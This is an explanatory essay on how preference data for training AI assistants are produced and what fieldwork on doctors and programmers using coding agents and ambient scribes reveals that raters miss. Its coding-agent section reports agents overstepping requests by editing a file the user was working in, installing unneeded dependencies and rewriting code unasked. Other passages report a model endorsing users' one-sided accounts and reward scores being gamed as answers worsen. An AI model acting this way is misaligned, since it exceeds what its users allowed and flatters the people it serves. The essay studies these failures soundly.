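# What fieldwork on professionals using AI shows that preference data misses

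## How preference data are made and what fieldwork is

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on *preference data*, which record which of two or more answers a person judged better. The people who make these judgments, called *raters*, read answers to questions that somebody else asked, pick the better one and move on to the next pair. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and social workers now commonly use assistants in their work, and researchers study that use directly through *fieldwork*. They watch the work, ask people about it, and compare what the AI drafted with what the professional finally signed. Preference datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of judgments, none tied to a particular job, while a typical field study covers a few dozen people in detail.

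### From one comparison to a trained assistant

Companies keep most of their preference data private, so the rating task is easiest to follow in a public dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the chipmaker Nvidia released, with just over 40,000 comparisons. Each comparison starts with a prompt that a real user typed to ChatGPT, and two different models from a pool of 17 each write an answer. When the prompt comes late in a longer conversation, the team replaces ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones from its own models, so the rater reads a different conversation from the one the user had.

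Three to five raters then judge the pair independently. Each rater picks a point on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marks neither answer as valid, and gives a reason in a sentence or two. Raters may search the web to check facts but may not use a language model. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. They count as expert raters, unlike lay raters, who have no training in the subject.

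The team then filters the judgments. If any rater marked neither answer as valid, the team drops the pair. Otherwise it keeps the three scores that are closest together and averages them, unless even those are far apart, in which case it drops the pair. Suppose five raters give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, where a plus favours the second answer. The team discards the two negative scores, rounds the average of the other three to +2, and records the second answer as better.

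What happens to the record afterwards is standard across the industry, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out step by step. Developers first build a *reward model*. This is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score *r*. They train it so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer raters would choose, using a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

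P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, it gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Training shows the reward model pair after pair and adjusts it in proportion to how far the probability it gave the raters' choice falls short of 100%. If the model scored A one point higher and the raters chose A, the shortfall is 27 percentage points. If they chose B, the shortfall is 73 points and the adjustment goes in the other direction.

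This formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no zero point that separates acceptable from unacceptable work, and a model can learn as strong a preference from two bad answers as from two good ones. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the less wrong of the pair.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The assistant writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is a stand-in for quality: under too much pressure the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, the reward model's training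 used 33,000 prompts and the reinforcement learning another 31,000. No rater has to read the answers in that final stage. The reward model stands in for the raters, and it can only pass on what their choices contained. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the pairs directly, which changes the mathematics more than the evidence.)

Preference data rely on comparisons, despite how little information a comparison carries, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one or say what makes it good. A rater can pick the more tactful of two letters, for example, even though nobody has managed to write down a formula for tact.

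### The other inputs to training

By 2026, preference data is one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to human feedback. Automatic checks are used where a computer can determine whether an answer is right, mostly in mathematics and coding. Rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, extend the method to open-ended tasks. An AI judge scores the answer on each criterion, and a program combines the scores into one reward. AI judges also produce preference data by choosing between two answers, sometimes guided by a written principle.

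Cost explains much of this. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one AI judgment costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human judgments are noisy but not strongly biased, while AI judgments are consistent and tend to share the same bias. Training recipes now mix the sources. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on problems with checkable answers, then added reward models based on preferences near the end to refine it. For several 2026 models, developers instead start by training a specialist version for each domain, then merge these into a single assistant.

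According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human judgments as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they could have used the strongest models in the world instead.

So an assistant won't necessarily miss the problems that raters miss. For example, a coding model that breaks a program can get a low reward from a failed test, with no rater involved. But scores from tests, rubrics and AI judges, like raters' preferences, don't come from someone who has to use the answer afterwards.

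### How fieldwork proceeds

Fieldworkers study people who have to use the AI's output in their work. In *observation*, a researcher sits in the clinic or office and notes what happens, including things nobody there would think to mention. *Contextual inquiry* adds questions during the work. For example, when a doctor deletes a line from an AI-drafted note, the researcher asks why before the doctor can forget the reason or tidy it up.

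Most studies of professionals and AI rely on *semi-structured interviews*, which are cheaper and need no access to confidential work. The researcher brings a list of topics but lets the conversation wander and follows up whatever seems promising. Researchers then do *thematic coding*, in which they attach short labels to passages in the transcripts and group the labels into themes. For example, if a social worker mentions cutting the small talk out of an AI summary, the passage might get the label "removes chat" and later be grouped with similar passages under a theme such as "writing for the next reader". A second researcher often codes some of the same transcripts as a check. Researchers may stop recruiting at *saturation*, the point where further interviews bring no new themes. They judge rather than measure when they have reached it, and it comes sooner when the participants resemble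 one another.

Such studies commonly have 15 to 40 participants, which is often enough to discover that a practice exists but too few to estimate precisely how common it is. If one professional in ten has a certain habit, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one person who has it. For a habit that 2% of the profession shares, the chance is only one in three. If 6 of the 20 report a habit, the 95% confidence interval for its share in the whole profession runs from about 15% to 52%. Real samples are less reliable than random ones because participants volunteer, and people with strong feelings about AI are probably more likely to do so.

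Twenty careful interviews can explain why people work the way they do. For example, they can establish that some lawyers retype AI text by hand, and what those lawyers think would go wrong if they didn't. Once researchers know to ask about the habit, they can use a survey to measure how common it is.

### Why asking is not enough

Three older ideas about work help explain why fieldworkers watch professionals and why they expect to find things that are not in any rater's instructions.

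The idea of *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that a person uses but cannot put into words, comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of a face, which we can recognize among a million others, usually without being able to say how. Medical students need weeks of practice before they can make out true shapes in a lung X-ray, and no description can replace that practice. Even a correct rule may not help. A cyclist who starts to tip should steer into a curve whose radius depends on the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tilt, but nobody learns to ride from this rule. Polanyi adds that skilled people may be entirely wrong about how they do what they do, so relying on interviews alone is risky. Professions similarly have tacit norms, which are standards that competent members follow and enforce but seldom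 write down.

Preference data can capture tacit knowledge, which is if anything an advantage. An experienced radiologist who compares two draft reports can reject the worse one without being able to say why, and the reward model can still learn from that choice. But a radiologist working as a rater has no access to the patient.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman uses the term *situated action* to describe how what people do depends in essential ways on their circumstances. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) argues that plans are mostly ways of talking about action before and after the fact. Suchman studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised "expert" help system, whose designers had assumed that users follow plans. She traced the troubles between users and the machine to the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances. In an example she borrows, a secretary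 asks whether a colleague will be there for the next ten minutes, and the colleague tells her to go ahead and take her break, although the question didn't mention one. Suchman also compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in view. A rater sees only the prompt and the two answers, which is like having the map without the terrain.

Suchman's argument also bears on research methods. People tend to describe their work afterwards as more orderly than it was, so an interview about last week's work is weaker evidence of how the work was done than an hour spent watching them do it. The interview is still good evidence of what they think the work requires.

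The third idea is *articulation work*. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, the sociologist Anselm Strauss (1988) uses the term for the effort of fitting tasks together so that work as a whole keeps flowing. This includes settling who does what, in which order, and what to do when something falls through. Some people do this as their official job, but much of it is implicit, and Strauss names the secretaries of research projects as its unsung heroes. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, applies the idea to AI assistants, which often need to be told things a colleague would take for granted, such as that the slides must follow the institution's template. She distinguishes *mundane* articulation, which only supplies such context, from *productive* articulation, which helps a person think a task through by explaining it. She doesn't test the distinction, but suggests doing so with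 diary studies and think-aloud sessions, where people voice their thoughts as they work. Most of this work happens before or around the final answer, so a rater who compares two finished answers has little chance to notice how much of it each one required.

### Ambient scribes and coding agents

Most of the field studies cover two kinds of tool. An *ambient scribe* records a consultation or meeting and drafts the official note from it. In a clinic, a phone or desk microphone records the conversation, software turns the speech into text, and a language model rewrites the text as a medical note under the usual headings. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it where needed and signs it as their own note. Social workers use similar tools for home visits and case meetings. The basic tool works only from the audio, so the draft will leave out a rash the doctor sees but doesn't mention, or something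 the doctor remembers about the patient from last year, unless the software can also draw on the patient's file. A doctor who adds such a detail may be making a correct but *ungrounded edit*, one that nothing in the model's inputs supports.

A *coding agent*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads, changes and runs code in a software project over many steps. It does this through what Lambert calls tool use. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model continues. To fix a bug, an agent might search the project for the relevant file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and try again, perhaps dozens of times before it reports back. The developer can interrupt or redirect it at any point. On a shared project, the finished change then usually goes to a maintainer, who has authority over what enters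 the code and can accept the change, reject it or send it back.

Both tools suit research because they leave records of what professionals do. Researchers can compare a scribe's draft with the signed note, and an agent's session log contains every request, correction and complaint. They can then check what professionals say they change against what they changed.

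## What raters' comparisons record and what they leave out

A rater's comparison of two answers can reflect only what the rater could see and had a reason to consider. The instructions developers give raters are therefore a good place to start, and Nvidia published its own in full.

### Inside the rating task

For HelpSteer3-Preference, a rater saw a conversation of at most 2,000 words and two possible answers to its last message. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues reproduce, raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They also tick boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or an unwarranted refusal, and explain each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. When they choose between the answers, overall helpfulness counts most, followed by correctness and then clarity, while length and complexity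 mostly break ties. For code, raters also consider whether the answer has enough comments and follows an established style.

The guidelines also list tasks that raters must flag and skip, and these exclusions matter more for professional work than the form does. Raters skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They also skip anything that contains a real person's name, address or other identifying details, and anything that depends on a file whose text isn't in the conversation. They treat each conversation as self-contained. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they remove much of what a doctor or solicitor might bring to an assistant on an ordinary day. For example, a rater would have to skip a request to summarise a real client's file because it contains personal details. Raters could still judge answers to general questions, such as how a drug works. The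 guidelines also tell raters to avoid first-person statements in their reasons, so they have no natural place to write "I wouldn't sign this".

Like Nvidia, the data-labelling company Toloka steered raters away from specialist work. Its *Modeling human preference* describes a set of 1,242 comparisons for which raters were told to skip any task that required university-level knowledge of a specific field.

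For Anthropic's first large public set, by contrast, crowdworkers wrote their own requests for help with any text-only task (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At every turn, they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate exercise, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic didn't define these terms, and mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

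Those crowdworkers had one advantage over Nvidia's raters because they knew what they had meant by the request. But they had made it up for the session, so little depended on the answer. They also preferred Anthropic's model about 57% of the time over professional writers who had written the assistant's side of the conversation. Bai and colleagues caution that this result may not represent performance on real-world tasks. Neither their dataset nor Nvidia's records what anybody did with an answer outside the chat.

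### Length, layout and a confident tone

Raters often disagree because they don't know what the answer is for. The best public evidence comes from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged each pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the pairs, not counting those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

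Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disagreements and labelled the causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of them, formatting in 20%, and a request with more than one reasonable reading in 20%. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14%. In one case, somebody asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Which is better depends on who is asking and how much they want to read. The rater knows neither, so it would be odd to call either vote a mistake.

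Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models in the standard way and found that the models favoured one answer about as firmly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. An assistant trained on those scores learns one style for everybody, regardless of how much time each reader has.

When raters share a preference, it is for longer answers. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model mark which answer in each pair was longer, more confident, better formatted and so on, then compared those marks with people's choices. Their measure, strength, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation beyond chance. On 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers, structured formatting scored 0.17, length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Admitting uncertainty scored −0.05.

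These numbers look small. If the two answers in every pair clearly differed on the trait, a strength of 0.16 would mean that visitors chose the longer answer 58% of the time, and 0.10 that they chose the more confident one 55% of the time. The preference for longer answers is stronger among MultiPref's crowdworkers, at 0.37, or about 68% by the same calculation.

These are all correlations. Longer answers often contain more correct and useful information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. But it is concerning that confidence correlates with winning votes almost as strongly as correctness does. Someone who has to check a draft before signing it may well want the doubtful parts marked so they know where to look.

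Findeis and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. The experimental version that competed on Chatbot Arena in 2025 gave a longer answer than the public release in nearly every pair, and was more enthusiastic. A developer trying to win votes might well build such a model, but the answers alone don't show why Meta built this one.

### Do raters have a preference to record?

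People sometimes give an opinion because somebody asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens often enough in preference data to affect what models learn. They used two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100 instead of choosing between pairs. In PRISM, people scored AI answers, many on controversial topics. In PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were. The team looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

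By that standard, 20% of the matched pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a reworded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the content was identical. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the content gave the rater nothing to have a view about. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. In most of the rest, the rater seemed to have misread the task.

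Leaving out the least consistent PluriHarms raters also flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this gap between the groups as the effect of filtering, but if the groups are equally large, dropping one moves the overall average by only 6 or 7 points.

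The direction of the effect is uncertain. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent and also produces a high average, so the scale itself could create part of the link. The PluriHarms comparison of reworded prompts used only seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

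Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether raters can spot a summary that omits the diagnosis. They are more relevant to questions of tone and judgment, such as how bluntly to word a letter to a grieving family. A doctor who has met the family has more information than a rater, but the study did not test whether that makes the doctor's judgment more stable.

### Who should be rating?

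Which raters a developer should hire depends on what the ratings are for, and developers seldom state that purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles raters could have, which lead to different hiring decisions.

| Model | What a rating does | Who should rate | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Applies the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider | People who are good at predicting what the developer would choose | As error, which the developer may overrule |
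| Evidence | Gives the developer information about a fact or about a community's standards | Experts for facts; usually a representative sample for community standards | As noise for facts; as part of the answer for standards |
| Authority | Helps settle a question on the public's behalf | A random or representative group of the public | Through a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

OpenAI's InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project under evidence, because it left crowdworkers to use their own judgment. Judging whether a medication dose is correct also falls under evidence, so the developer should want raters who know about doses.

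Coyne warns against mixing raters' roles without noticing. If a company asks raters what their community finds offensive but dismisses those who disagree with its staff, it will learn mostly what its staff think. Some combinations make sense. For example, a company that wants its assistant to be correct can extend its wishes by hiring raters who know the facts.

Coyne's examples don't include tacit professional norms, but these seem closest to evidence about a community's standards. The people who write and read handover notes largely determine what makes a good one, and a software company has no special insight into this. To learn such norms from ratings, a developer would want raters from across the profession and would record where they differ. Patients and clients may also deserve a say, since the notes are about them.

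HelpSteer3-Preference does nearly the opposite, because Nvidia's filtering screens out dissenting judgments and the most contested pairs. That is reasonable for facts, but for norms it can remove the very cases where good practice varies. It also makes raters look more unanimous than they were. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For raw judgments, before any such filtering, Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia set. (The figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately.)

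### Do expert raters close the gap?

In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs of responses, so their verdicts can be compared. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even then, the experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' in 23.6% of cases. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of cases, and in 14.4% one group picked a winner where the other saw a tie.

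So expertise changes the verdict fairly often, but experts don't share a settled standard. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Experts also still favor longer responses. Findeis and colleagues measured the strength of this preference at 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, or about 65% by the calculation above, only slightly below the figure for crowdworkers.

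The rating form may be part of the problem. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that MultiPref's raters also marked whether their preference was clear or slight, and separately judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to train better reward models with this extra information. Raters' stated strength of preference made no significant difference on an outside benchmark, but agreement among the four raters helped by 3 percentage points. A single expert's judgment of how much better an answer is may therefore be of little use without a second opinion.

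Experts do better when asked about something specific. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied almost 9,000 answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote to people venting or seeking advice on Reddit. They checked whether each answer endorsed the person's own account of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame. The model did this more when told to reply as a close friend and less when told to reply as a therapist. Lay raters nonetheless found the friend and therapist answers similarly helpful. By majority vote, they caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified.

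Clinically trained raters closed that gap without meeting the person who wrote the post, because they knew what to look for in the text. Two AI judges given written definitions of each behaviour largely agreed with them, which suggests that a good description of the fault can partly substitute for expertise.

Smaller medical studies point to similar tensions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers to questions written as a patient might ask them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians scored higher for accuracy and completeness tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is only a hint, but it shows why a claim that one answer is better should specify for whom.

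Physicians also disagree among themselves about which answer is better. In *MedSonor* (2026), a paper on medical models that take audio as input, six physicians compared answers from competing systems. All six judged a shared set of 18 comparisons and were unanimous on only four. The two most senior agreed on nine of 17 comparisons (52.9%), too few for a precise estimate.

Some of this disagreement would exist in any clinic. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose what to do in 50 written cases. Pairs of physicians chose the same action in 38% to 82% of cases. A company that hired any one of them as a rater would get that physician's priorities along with the medical knowledge.

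For some tasks, experts add very little. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares crowd labels for anti-immigrant content in TikTok posts with those of an independent expert. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the items where the crowd was unanimous and on 71.8% of those where it was split. If ordinary readers can see what matters, a label that a few of them agree on is nearly as good as an expert's and much cheaper.

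### What an expert rater still lacks

Suppose a family doctor working as a rater compares two AI drafts of a referral letter to a heart specialist. Medical training lets the doctor reject a draft that gives the wrong dose or misses a warning sign. If both drafts are medically sound, the doctor has to choose on general grounds such as clarity and completeness.

The doctor who sees the patient knows the case history. An earlier referral for the same symptoms may have come to nothing, so the new letter has to explain what has changed. A rater sees only the history in the prompt, which under HelpSteer3's rules can't include anything that identifies a real patient. Similarly, a programmer rating correct, well-commented code can't tell whether it duplicates an existing function without seeing the rest of the project.

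The letter will also have readers the rater never meets. The specialist may skim it for one piece of information, a receptionist may use it to decide how soon to book the appointment, and the patient may read it at home. A sentence that helps the specialist could frighten the patient. HelpSteer3's guidelines deal with audience mainly by having raters judge whether the language is too simple or too complex for the prompt, which is hard if the prompt doesn't say who will read the result.

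The treating doctor also signs the letter and is liable if something goes wrong, so has reason to worry about even a small chance of a serious error. A rater who makes a mistake risks losing, at most, some pay or a place on the project. This difference probably affects how closely people read, though none of the rating studies above measured that effect.

Raters' comparisons also don't record how reading a draft takes time from other work. The MedSonor physicians each completed 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half, or 45 seconds apiece. Raters can be in a hurry, then, but they have nothing else to do in those 45 seconds. For a doctor with a full waiting room, every unnecessary paragraph in every letter takes time from the next patient. That doctor could easily prefer the shorter draft where a rater mildly preferred the longer one.

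Finally, raters don't see what happens when a response is used, so they can repeat a misjudgment without ever finding out. By contrast, a treating doctor may hear that the specialist rejected the referral or called to ask what the letter was for. Programmers get similar feedback when a project's maintainers review their changes.

Developers could supply some of what is missing by writing realistic case histories, naming the intended readers and setting a time limit, though each judgment would then cost more. They could also wait for outcomes, at least when these arrive quickly. Liability is much harder to imitate, because raters know that no patient will come to harm.

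### Three questions for a field finding

These differences suggest a way to sort the failures and unwritten norms that fieldworkers report about AI at work. For each, one can ask these questions in order and stop at the first yes.

1. **Could a lay rater have seen it?** Any careful reader of the prompt and the answer could notice that a summary contradicts itself or ignores part of the request.
2. **Could an expert rater have seen it?** A wrong dose is there in the text, but it takes training to recognise it.
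3. **Could only someone doing the job have seen it?** A letter may be accurate and well written but leave out the one detail that this specialist always asks for.

Raters can miss a failure that is visible to them. Chi and colleagues' lay raters could see endorsement but missed 40% of the agreed cases. If a failure that any reader could spot keeps turning up at work, raters probably had the information they needed to catch it. They may have overlooked it, or they may have seen it and still preferred the answer for its length or polish.

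The answers also depend on how the developer sets up the task. If the prompt said what the specialist always asks for, an expert rater could catch the omission, and probably a lay rater could too. So even when the answer to the third question is yes, preference data could still capture the norm if the developer first collected the missing information from the workplace and put it in the prompt.

### The case for preference data

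Preference data has some advantages over fieldwork. The datasets are far larger than any field study, and because several raters judge the same pair under the same instructions, researchers can measure how often raters disagree and which way they lean. A company can also repeat the comparisons cheaply on a new model. Preference data showed that experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons, which interviews with 20 doctors could not have shown.

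Large numbers of comparisons also cancel out some of the noise. Jha found that MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers judged them. But Jha estimates that switching raters would move at least one model on a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so errors that cancel out in a ranking could still affect it, although Jha didn't test this.

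The most serious objection is that public datasets may be a poor guide to what leading companies use. Nvidia excluded medical and legal advice from a dataset it planned to give away, but a company collecting data for its own use needn't do the same. The specialists OpenAI and Anthropic hire may well see full case files and know who the reader is. HelpSteer3's answers also came from models that were popular in August 2024, so they are old by the field's standards.

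An assistant might have learned a norm that no rater could have seen, either from textbooks, professional forums or court judgments in its original training text, or later from physician-written rubrics. Gaps in public preference data are therefore good reason to suspect that assistants will fail in certain ways at work, but someone has to watch people use them to find out whether they do.

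## Watching professionals work with AI

Researchers have so far watched professionals using AI only in small studies, one of 13 programmers and another of 29 medical consultations. Studies this small can't show how often something goes wrong, but they give the best view of what happens between the request and the finished work.

### Developers at their own desks

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use coding agents on tasks they had chosen themselves. (To "vibe code" is to trust what the agent writes without reading it carefully.) Each developer worked for 45 minutes over Zoom while thinking aloud, then gave a 30-minute interview. All had at least three years of professional experience, with a median of nine. Eight brought tasks from their jobs, and five brought open-source or personal projects. The team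 also surveyed 99 experienced developers, found through AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

All 13 developers controlled the implementation at some level, but in different ways. Nine, all working within their own expertise, reviewed every change the agent made. Five of them asked the agent to fix what they didn't like, and four mostly fixed it by hand. One of those four said this saved explaining everything again later. Three developers working in unfamiliar areas didn't necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and whether the program worked. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain a codebase he didn't know.

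Two developers had built plans of more than 70 steps with an agent's help, yet neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. Huang and colleagues found this by counting the instructions in the recorded prompts. A developer probably wouldn't volunteer that figure in an interview.

Several moments in these sessions imply a rule for how an agent should behave, although Huang and colleagues address their advice to developers. One developer wanted people to be able to score annotations in a program by pressing a key from 1 to 4. He listed the steps in a single long prompt, then told the agent to "do just step 1". His instruction implies that an agent should stop where the user says to stop, even if the next step is already written down and looks easy. A lay rater could check whether the agent stopped there, because the instruction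 is in the prompt.

Two other developers refused dependencies that the agent tried to install. A dependency is outside code that a project relies on, and somebody has to keep it up to date and watch it for security flaws. An expert rater could spot a pointless dependency, but the project's maintainers should decide whether to take on a useful one, so the agent should ask them first.

The developer working in an unfamiliar codebase was editing a file when the agent changed the same file without being asked. "Well, that's not nice," he said. The agent should have stayed within the request and kept out of a file its user was editing. But the change may have been good code, and a rater who saw only the result would have had no reason to object. Even a rater with a full record of the agent's actions might not have known that the developer was editing that file at the time.

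Other developers had similar trouble. Eight of the 13 said agents might do more than they asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. In the survey, 17 respondents considered agents unsuitable for working with existing or old code, while three considered them suitable. One complained that the agent often wrote its own version of functions that core libraries already provided.

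Survey respondents also reported changing the agent's code about half the time, a rough estimate based on an average answer of 3.0 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Only 6% of the people the team emailed responded, and they were probably keener on AI than most developers.

If the 13 developers were a random sample, finding nine careful reviewers would be consistent with anywhere from 42% to 87% of all developers reviewing carefully. A researcher was also watching, which could have made them read more carefully than usual. The unwanted edit is more reliable evidence, because the researcher's presence is unlikely to have made the agent change the wrong file. Agents have improved since these sessions in autumn 2025, and Huang and colleagues accept that developers may now need to read less of the code line by line, but more capable agents still need to detect when a user wants to work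 without them.

### Seven months in a studio

A 45-minute session can't show how people's habits change. In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed participants for seven months. The researchers met them regularly in what they call a studio, rather than in their offices, and participants brought conversation logs and written notes about their work. Between meetings, participants did exercises such as annotating their own chat histories or giving several models the same prompt. The findings come mainly from the first of four groups, which consisted of eight final-year master's students at Sciences Po, an elite university in Paris. All had internships, consulting projects or research work in fields such as law and economics. They were new to professional work, but the group produced 30 hours of recorded meetings, more than 600 conversations with AI models and 400 pages of notes.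 They also read and annotated drafts of the findings.

Alcaras and Ricci use *configuration work* for the effort to make a general-purpose model usable in a particular job, and they describe four consequences. *Discretization* means cutting work into pieces the model can handle. One law student found that she had to break up what had felt like one task, because the model kept trying to do everything at once. *Cluttering* is the build-up of small extra tasks, such as writing prompts, reading long answers and working out what went wrong. One participant liked to add "this is very important for my work" to his prompts, partly because it let him believe he had made enough effort.

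*Attunement* is the gradual adjustment of people's habits and expectations to the model's limits. Participants compared the model to an intern who never learns. A real intern, one of them said, would "revise her emails five times" without a reminder. Some also used the model for work they were embarrassed to show colleagues. One student had it write short scripts for phone calls, which she hardly looked at but found reassuring. Finally, *desaturation* is when work loses its colour as it turns into copying, pasting and managing output. An economics student remembered when getting a program to run "felt like a real event". With ChatGPT she got her results but no longer felt she had accomplished much.

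Attunement could affect preference data directly. If people stop asking for things they believe the model can't do, and scale back their other requests to fit it, the user prompts behind datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference will under-represent the work that suits the model worst. Alcaras and Ricci don't make this argument, and evidence from eight students couldn't establish it. A developer could test it by comparing all the work people do in a day with the work they bring to the assistant.

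The students also wanted different things from code than the developers Huang and colleagues studied. The economics student cared only that her code ran, not whether it was pretty or fast. Professional developers care whether code is easy to read and maintain, because other people will have to do both. The student would rate code honestly, but many of her choices would be wrong for a software company.

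None of the students enjoyed using the models, while the developers Huang and colleagues surveyed rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6. The groups differ in too many ways to be sure why, but one possible reason is that the developers had ways to steer and check their agents, while several students felt that better prompts made no predictable difference.

### A scribe in the consulting room

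Cresswell and colleagues (2026) studied a National Health Service pilot in England of an ambient scribe designed to work inside the patient record. For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, they interviewed 45 people, including doctors, medical secretaries, managers and suppliers. They also spent 16 hours observing 29 consultations in two general practices and two hospital clinics, partly before the pilot and partly during it.

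Clinicians began to say more of the reasoning behind their questions aloud because the scribe struggled to capture it. One GP described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room" and becoming more robotic. A researcher observing a hospital clinic noted that one clinician at times spoke rather mechanically to both the scribe and the patient. The interviews and observations support each other, which strengthens the finding. Some clinicians thought that explaining their reasoning was good practice, while others found that it disrupted the conversation. Many also said they made more eye contact with patients now that they weren't typing.

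A rater who checks two draft notes against a transcript doesn't consider how the transcript was produced. In these clinics, the doctor had already done some of the scribe's work by producing a transcript it could use. The finished note doesn't show this articulation work, so two scribes could write equally good notes even if one required far more of a performance from the doctor.

The drafts also caused trouble at the next appointment. One GP needed five minutes to read the AI's account of the previous consultation, when brief notes would normally have taken 20 seconds. A few users found that the AI's summaries, unlike their own, didn't bring the patient back to mind. Doctors write notes partly to remind themselves of the patient months later, and a full, accurate summary can fail to do that. Raters can't test for this because they have no memory of the patient.

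The right length for a clinical note depends on the setting and on who is writing, so scribes shouldn't simply write less. Hospital doctors generally wanted more detail than GPs did, and several clinicians liked having a fuller record in case of a legal complaint. One GP said that less experienced colleagues write paragraphs where older ones write a couple of lines. The doctors had seldom needed to explain what length they wanted until software started writing for them.

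Many clinicians spent a lot of time between consultations cutting unneeded detail from the AI scribe's drafts and adding what was missing. Some of the missing items, such as prescription numbers and reimbursement codes, belonged in the record even though nobody had said them aloud. In one hospital clinic, which used a separate scribe on a phone, a researcher watched a clinician copy the patient's history, medicines and test results into the scribe by hand.

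The participants were confident users of technology and open to AI, so less willing colleagues might have reported more problems. Even so, none of them supported a full roll-out of the integrated scribe at that stage. The pilot was short, and some clinicians were also using the other scribe, which makes it harder to tell which product caused which problems. Cresswell and colleagues had hoped to estimate how much time the scribe saved, but participants couldn't give reliable figures, and having an observer time their work might have produced better ones.

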